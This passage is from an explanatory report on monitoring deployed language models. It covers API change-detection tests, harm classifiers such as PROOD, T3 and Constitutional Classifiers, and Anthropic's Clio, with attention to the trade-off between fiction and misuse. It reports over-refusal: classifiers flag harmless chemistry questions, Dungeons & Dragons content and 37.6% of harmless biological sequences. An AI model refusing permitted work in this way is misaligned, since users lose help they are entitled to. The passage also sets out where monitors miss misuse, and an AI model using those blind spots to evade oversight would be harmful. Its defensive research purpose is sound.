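The sum runs over the n tokens that appear in either set of results. If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.56 and another's from −1.20 to −1.06, S is (0.06 + 0.14)/2 = 0.10. A permutation test then shuffles the requests between the two groups. If 3 of 1,000 shuffles give a value of at least 0.10, the p-value is 0.003.

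Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on 290 altered versions of five open models, made by further training, removing weights or adding noise. They compared it with a 100-question algebra exam and with model equality testing, an existing two-sample test that uses longer replies.

| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
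| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap considerably, so the clearest advantage over the exam is lower cost. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also found model equality testing weak at detecting models running at reduced numerical precision. On smaller models, the test usually detected the change about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate.

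The low cost let Chauvin and colleagues check 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 in models whose weights are public. To limit false alarms, they counted a shift only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average for that service and met a minimum absolute size. But they couldn't measure the false positive rate, because no provider confirmed a change. They say they asked four providers; two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details.

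Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities. To detect changes in the rest, their paper *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0 a model should always choose the most probable token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny variations on the server can change which one it chooses. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the same token appears every time.

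The test sends five such prompts three times each. If both tokens are equally likely, the three replies to one prompt will match by chance a quarter of the time, but all five prompts will give matching replies only about once in 1,000 checks. The method reached an AUROC of 0.9 at a cost of about $2.20 a year. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 services, it found 8 lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger model.

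### What fixed prompts miss

These tests can detect that a model has changed, but they don't show what changed or whether it matters. Every planned release would trigger them. Wu and colleagues note that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced the model behind an unchanged API name with a version less prone to repetition. The tests would be correct to flag that change, even though Xiaomi intended it as an improvement.

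To find the goblins with fixed prompts, an operator would need realistic questions and many more replies. At the example's rate of 2 mentions per 10,000 replies, it would take about 15,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Asking the same questions under each personality would also show whether the habit had spread, much as OpenAI's comparison during training did.

A fault that affects few requests is difficult to catch from outside. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a tester sending independent prompts would have needed 373 of them for a 95% chance of reaching the wrong servers at least once. At a rate of 16%, the tester would have needed only 18. Anthropic's engineers could send the fixed prompts to each group of servers separately, so that a fault in one group isn't averaged with normal results from the others. They wouldn't need to read users'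 conversations to do this.

Other faults are outside the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, mistakenly deleted earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added an instruction to write less. Each change affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general decline. The deletion bug began only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. None of the changes affected the API, so hourly prompts sent there would not have revealed the problems.

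Anthropic's evaluations initially missed these problems too. The company eventually tested individual lines of the system prompt on a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop from the instruction to write less. Meanwhile, according to InfoQ (2026), a user named Stella Laurenzo had audited 6,852 Claude Code sessions and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first. Records of real work like these can reveal faults that appear only in long sessions, but the traffic mix is again a problem, because a programmer's tasks also change from month to month.

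## Crime fiction and criminal requests: separating the unusual from the harmful

ChatGPT's goblins were odd but fairly harmless. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving away a password or other private details, can do real damage while reading like any other message from an IT department. Unusual and harmful are separate properties, and an output can have either, both or neither:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
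|---|---|---|
| Usual | A recipe for lentil soup | A routine-looking phishing email |
| Unusual | A surreal poem about a staircase | Medical advice in rhyming couplets that recommends a dangerous dose |

An anomaly score measures only how unusual an output is, so it flags both the poem and the couplets and passes both the email and the recipe. Changing the threshold can't fix this. A separate baseline for poetry helps with the poem, which is less unusual among other poems, but a baseline for office text doesn't help with the email, because it is typical of office text too.

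### How many flags are right

Misuse is also rare. Suppose one output in 10,000 is misuse, and a detector has a recall of 57% and an FPR of 1%, as in the earlier example of office text. A million outputs then include 100 cases of misuse, and the detector flags 57 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. The share of flags that are right is

57 / (57 + 9,999) ≈ 0.6%.

A reviewer would have to read about 176 flagged outputs to find each case of misuse. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.006% for half the flags to be right at the same recall.

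A recall of 57% is optimistic because the example assumed that anomalies score well above normal text. If phishing emails score the same as ordinary emails, the detector catches only 1% of them, and a flagged output is no more likely to be misuse than one picked at random.

### The case for treating harm as unusual

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Trust The Typical*: legitimate requests occupy a fairly concentrated region of embedding space, and attacks on a model have to depart from normal language to work. Their detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. It embeds each new prompt with three encoders, measures its position relative to its nearest safe neighbours, and flags it if that position is unusual for a safe prompt. In principle, it could catch new kinds of attack.

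With thresholds that catch 95% of the harmful items, T3 flagged only about 2% of safe prompts when the harmful items were offensive tweets, and under 1% when they were requests that broke rules about code. But the safe prompts came from the same general collections as T3's reference, so a detector that flagged every tweet or every request about code would also have done very well. These tests don't show how often T3 would flag a harmless tweet or program.

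T3 did worse when harmful and harmless prompts were harder to tell apart. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful, its false positive rate was 22% to 25%, depending on the version. The rate for Llama Guard 3, a conventional safety classifier, was 15%. On XSTest, whose prompts are short and plainly worded, T3 had to flag 81% to 88% of the safe prompts to catch 95% of the harmful ones. The argument therefore seems to hold for attacks that distort language, but people can also make harmful requests in ordinary words.

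### Reading the reply with the request

*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks "How can I kill a child". This could be a violent request or a programmer's question about a child process, which is a program started by another program. A reply about operating systems would resolve the ambiguity, so PROOD scores the prompt and response together.

The operator first names a category to catch, such as "violence". Llama 3 writes 200 prompts that fit the label and 200 that don't, working a random common word into each one for variety. The model then answers all 400 prompts. An encoder turns each prompt and each response into a list of numbers, and PROOD joins the two lists into one, Z. It fits one Gaussian to the examples that fit the label and another to those that don't. The score for a new exchange is

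Λ(Z) = log p₊(Z) − log p₋(Z),

where p₊ is the density for examples that fit the label and p₋ is the density for the others.

A full covariance matrix would have over 8 million entries, far too many to estimate from 200 examples. PROOD keeps only the variance of each coordinate and the covariance between matching coordinates of the prompt and response.

The score measures which of two sets of examples an exchange resembles more. It doesn't measure distance from normal outputs, although Tint calls this out-of-distribution detection. A surreal poem can therefore pass if it is more like the non-violent examples, however strange it is.

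PROOD updates the score as the model writes. It flags the exchange if Λ rises above log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, and passes it if Λ falls below −4.6. If neither happens within 20 tokens, the exchange passes. Deciding this early saves time, but a story that becomes harmful on its third page would already have passed.

Tint reports results as F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. COOD, an earlier detector, took only the prompts as input.

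| Benchmark | What the detector should flag | PROOD | COOD | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM | Questions that need unavailable tools, such as live weather data | 0.987 | 0.943 | 0.805 |
| OR-Bench | Toxic prompts, among harmless ones that sound toxic | 0.927 | 0.891 | 0.911 |
| AdvBench | Requests for illegal or unethical help | 0.934 | 0.871 | 0.784 |

OR-Bench is the most relevant test, with 100 harmless and 100 toxic prompts from each of ten categories. Tint doesn't give a separate false positive rate for the harmless prompts. If the errors were evenly split between the two groups, the rate would be about 7%. It should be lower on ordinary traffic, because these prompts are deliberately confusing. None of the tests covered fiction.

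PROOD's advantage over COOD could come partly from its different scoring formula. Tint also tested a COOD-style score that apparently used both the prompt and the response, and this score had an F1 of 0.922 on AdvBench and 0.912 on OR-Bench. This suggests that using the response accounts for much of the improvement on both benchmarks.

However, some of the published figures can't be right. Tint reports that COOD reached 95% recall on AdvBench at an FPR of 7.8%. Its AUROC must then be at least 0.95 × (1 − 0.078), or about 0.88, but the paper gives 0.821.

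### Training on invented outliers

Another way to teach a detector about content is to show it artificial examples of outliers it might receive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3 70B to write these examples. For a distant domain such as mathematics, the model wrote a few samples and then used them as a pattern for the rest. It based outliers close to the normal data on real normal examples.

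They then trained Llama 2 13B to label each item as acceptable, unacceptable or out-of-distribution. This separates harm from novelty better than a single anomaly score does. But each item gets only one label, so the dangerous rhyming couplets could count as harmful or unusual, but not both.

The tests used two kinds of normal data. One was online comments, both toxic and harmless. The other was prompts and chatbot responses about non-violent unethical behaviour from BeaverTails, a collection labelled for harm. These responses included both acceptable and misaligned ones, so a misaligned response could be normal and an outlier could be harmless.

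The table shows the share of outliers that each detector accepts when its FPR is 5%, which Abbas and colleagues call the "false positive rate". The last column shows the best of four standard scores that used no outliers in training.

| Normal data | Outliers | Accepted after training on invented outliers | Accepted after training on real outliers | Accepted by best standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
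| Online comments | Mathematics problems | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Online comments | Programming tasks | 0% | 0% | 80.8% |
| Online comments | Film reviews | 10.2% | 0.1% | 61.9% |
| Online comments | A different collection of toxic text | 12.7% | 4.8% | 83.8% |
| BeaverTails | Mathematics problems | 0% | 0.2% | 24.5% |
| BeaverTails | Programming tasks | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 55.8% | 22.0% | 89.7% |
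| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 66.4% | 50.6% | 91.7% |

The perfect results are all on mathematics and programming, which look nothing like the normal data. On the other BeaverTails categories, recall was only 44% and 34%, and many outliers went undetected even after training on real ones. Crime fiction and criminal requests share a lot of vocabulary, so separating them is probably closer to these harder tests.

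Abbas and colleagues suggest letting mathematics and code skip harmful-content filters, which they consider irrelevant to such material. An unusual item would then get less scrutiny instead of more. This saves money but is risky for code, since programs can be harmful too.

### Written rules and a second look

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters built from a written list of allowed and disallowed content. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude generates example prompts and answers for each class of content, and the filters learn from these examples. The filters mainly target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whether or not the wording is unusual.

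The first prototype refused too many harmless queries. An updated version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the random sample of 5,000. The increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers also added 23.7% to computing costs.

Error rates were much higher than this small average on technical subjects. The full paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports an FPR of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a harder exam. Larger classifiers generally made fewer errors on both, so the paper attributes the errors mainly to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry.

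*BioFirewall* (2026) found similar problems when general-purpose models had to judge whether biological sequences were hazardous. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of toxins, but also with 37.6% of harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of toxins and 6.6% of harmless sequences. Few users submit biological sequences, so these refusals would barely affect a chatbot's overall refusal rate, but they could make the chatbot useless to a biologist.

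In 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* introduced a classifier that evaluates each answer together with its request, as PROOD does. This made the filter more accurate but increased the compute it needed by 50%. Anthropic therefore added a probe that runs before the classifier and uses little compute. The probe monitors Claude's activations in every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges for closer checking instead of refusing them.

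United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports that the first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges. During a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the complete system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and Anthropic says it adds about 1% to computing costs. In a million harmless exchanges, roughly 55,000 would get a closer check and 500 would end in a refusal. The first stage can make many mistakes because most of them don't affect the user.

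When misuse is rare, even this error rate can produce more wrong refusals than correct ones. If one exchange in 10,000 were misuse and the system caught every case, a million exchanges would produce 100 correct refusals and about 500 wrong ones. The 0.05% rate is also an average over all subjects, and Anthropic doesn't give a separate figure for fiction.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) more directly addresses one difficulty with fiction, figurative language. Each set of rules for its classifier specifies whether the classifier must allow for such language, which it must for violence but not for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone who says they "could murder a curry" is just hungry, whereas instructions for making a nerve agent have no comparable innocent reading. The rules also describe legitimate uses close to each prohibited one.

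### Dungeons & Dragons and other false alarms

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how a deployed system treats fiction. The paper describes Anthropic's system, also called Clio, for studying patterns across large numbers of conversations. A model summarises each conversation, the system groups similar summaries using their embeddings, and a model then titles each group, or cluster.

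Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure explains about half the variance in the other.

The classifiers often wrongly flagged discussions of Dungeons & Dragons creatures' combat statistics, such as sword damage and hit points. They also flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because of the personal details, and harmless programming questions related to security. A content classifier can therefore react to surface features, much as an anomaly score does.

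The same classifiers seemed too lenient on other fiction. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Lowering the threshold to catch more of these would probably also flag more Dungeons & Dragons games.

The 60% and 31% figures don't measure recall, since some conversations in those clusters may have been within the rules. Another model produced the ratings, which Tamkin and colleagues treated as correct for this comparison. They don't report what share of the Dungeons & Dragons conversations the classifiers flagged.

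Clio can also reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. It also removed a network of accounts that used identical prompts for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't generally remove an account for a single violation of this kind, but it removed these because they were coordinated. Clio can't identify a single extreme case, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

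### Four checks in sequence

An operator could combine these methods, starting with automatic checks on each output and ending with a person:

| Check | What it adds | Published error rates on fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Domain baseline | Compares a story with other stories, so ordinary fiction causes fewer alarms | FPRs for human-written poems and plot summaries, from detectors of machine-written text |
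| Content judgment | Asks whether the reply would help someone do harm | Clio's flag rates for two clusters, which aren't error rates; no separate FPR for PROOD or Anthropic's classifiers |
| Pattern across an account | Finds repetition and coordination between conversations | None from Clio |
| Human review | Considers the whole conversation and its likely purpose | None from Clio |

The published figures for the first check measure how well it recognises machine-written poems, so they are little evidence of how well it would detect misuse. Probes for deception also flag harmless fiction, but the studies don't report how often.

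Using the domain baseline to decide which outputs the content judge sees would be a mistake. Suppose the judge has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and its errors are unrelated to those of the anomaly score. These are the results for a million outputs, 100 of them misuse:

| Arrangement | Misuse caught | Harmless outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score alone | 57 | 9,999 | 0.6% |
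| Content judge alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Content judge sees only what the anomaly score flags | 51 | 100 | 34% |

The last arrangement depends on misuse looking unusual. At two minutes per flag, it would reduce human review from about 335 hours to 5, but if the misuse consists of ordinary-looking phishing emails, only one in 100 would reach the judge. The judge should therefore check everything. Anthropic can use a first stage that takes little compute because its probe screens for harmful content rather than unusual text.

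The assumption of unrelated errors is also too optimistic for fiction. A murder scene may be both unusual and violent, so both checks could wrongly flag it.

An anomaly score is more useful as an additional reason to examine an output closely. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combined a guard model, a classifier trained to judge safety, with perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance. On average, the combination caught 7 percentage points more misaligned outputs than the guard model alone, and did better on all but one dataset.

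Counting flags across an account can make errors on fiction worse. Suppose an operator investigates any account with at least five flags in 100 replies. A harmless user whose replies have a 1% FPR has a 0.3% chance of reaching five. A novelist whose fiction has a 17% FPR, as it did under the pooled threshold in the office-and-fiction example, is almost certain to reach five. The operator therefore needs to correct for domain before counting.

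Human review can correct such mistakes, because a person can see that a threatening letter belongs to chapter 12 of a novel. Anthropic doesn't act automatically on Clio's clusters alone, and a small number of authorised staff review suspicious ones. Tamkin and colleagues warn that this review work can be repetitive and distressing, which is another reason to limit how much material people have to review.

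### The novelist's objection and the reply

Crime writers need to depict murders, frauds and poisonings, and a refusal may stop them from writing a scene at all. Yi and colleagues found that models already play immoral characters less faithfully, which suggests that stricter filters would make this worse. Writers may also avoid dark subjects if they know a stranger could read their drafts.

The privacy objection is strongest against checks across an account. When Anthropic uses Clio to study general usage, it discards small clusters and removes those that contain private information. Its safety investigations omit these protections and can trace results to individual accounts so that Anthropic can act against those accounts. Anthropic restricts access to these results, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that users may still find the system invasive and that such tools could threaten civil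 liberties.

Harmful instructions work just as well when a character recites them, which is the argument against leniency with fiction. Clio's results suggest that a deployed system can already be too lenient.

These positions are easier to reconcile when the harm depends on technical detail. A thriller writer has to convince readers that a character can make a poison, but doesn't need to give quantities that work, so leaving them out barely weakens the story. A content judge could consider the fictional setting when assessing violent or threatening language, but ignore it when a reply contains usable instructions for serious harm. HaloGuard's rules on figurative language make a similar distinction.

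A con artist's letter in a novel is harder to judge, because it could also work as a real phishing email and has no technical details to remove. A novelist probably needs only one such letter, so someone who asks for 400 versions addressed to customers of different banks is probably not writing a novel. But if the requests are spread over many conversations, the operator can discover this only by reviewing the account's conversations together.
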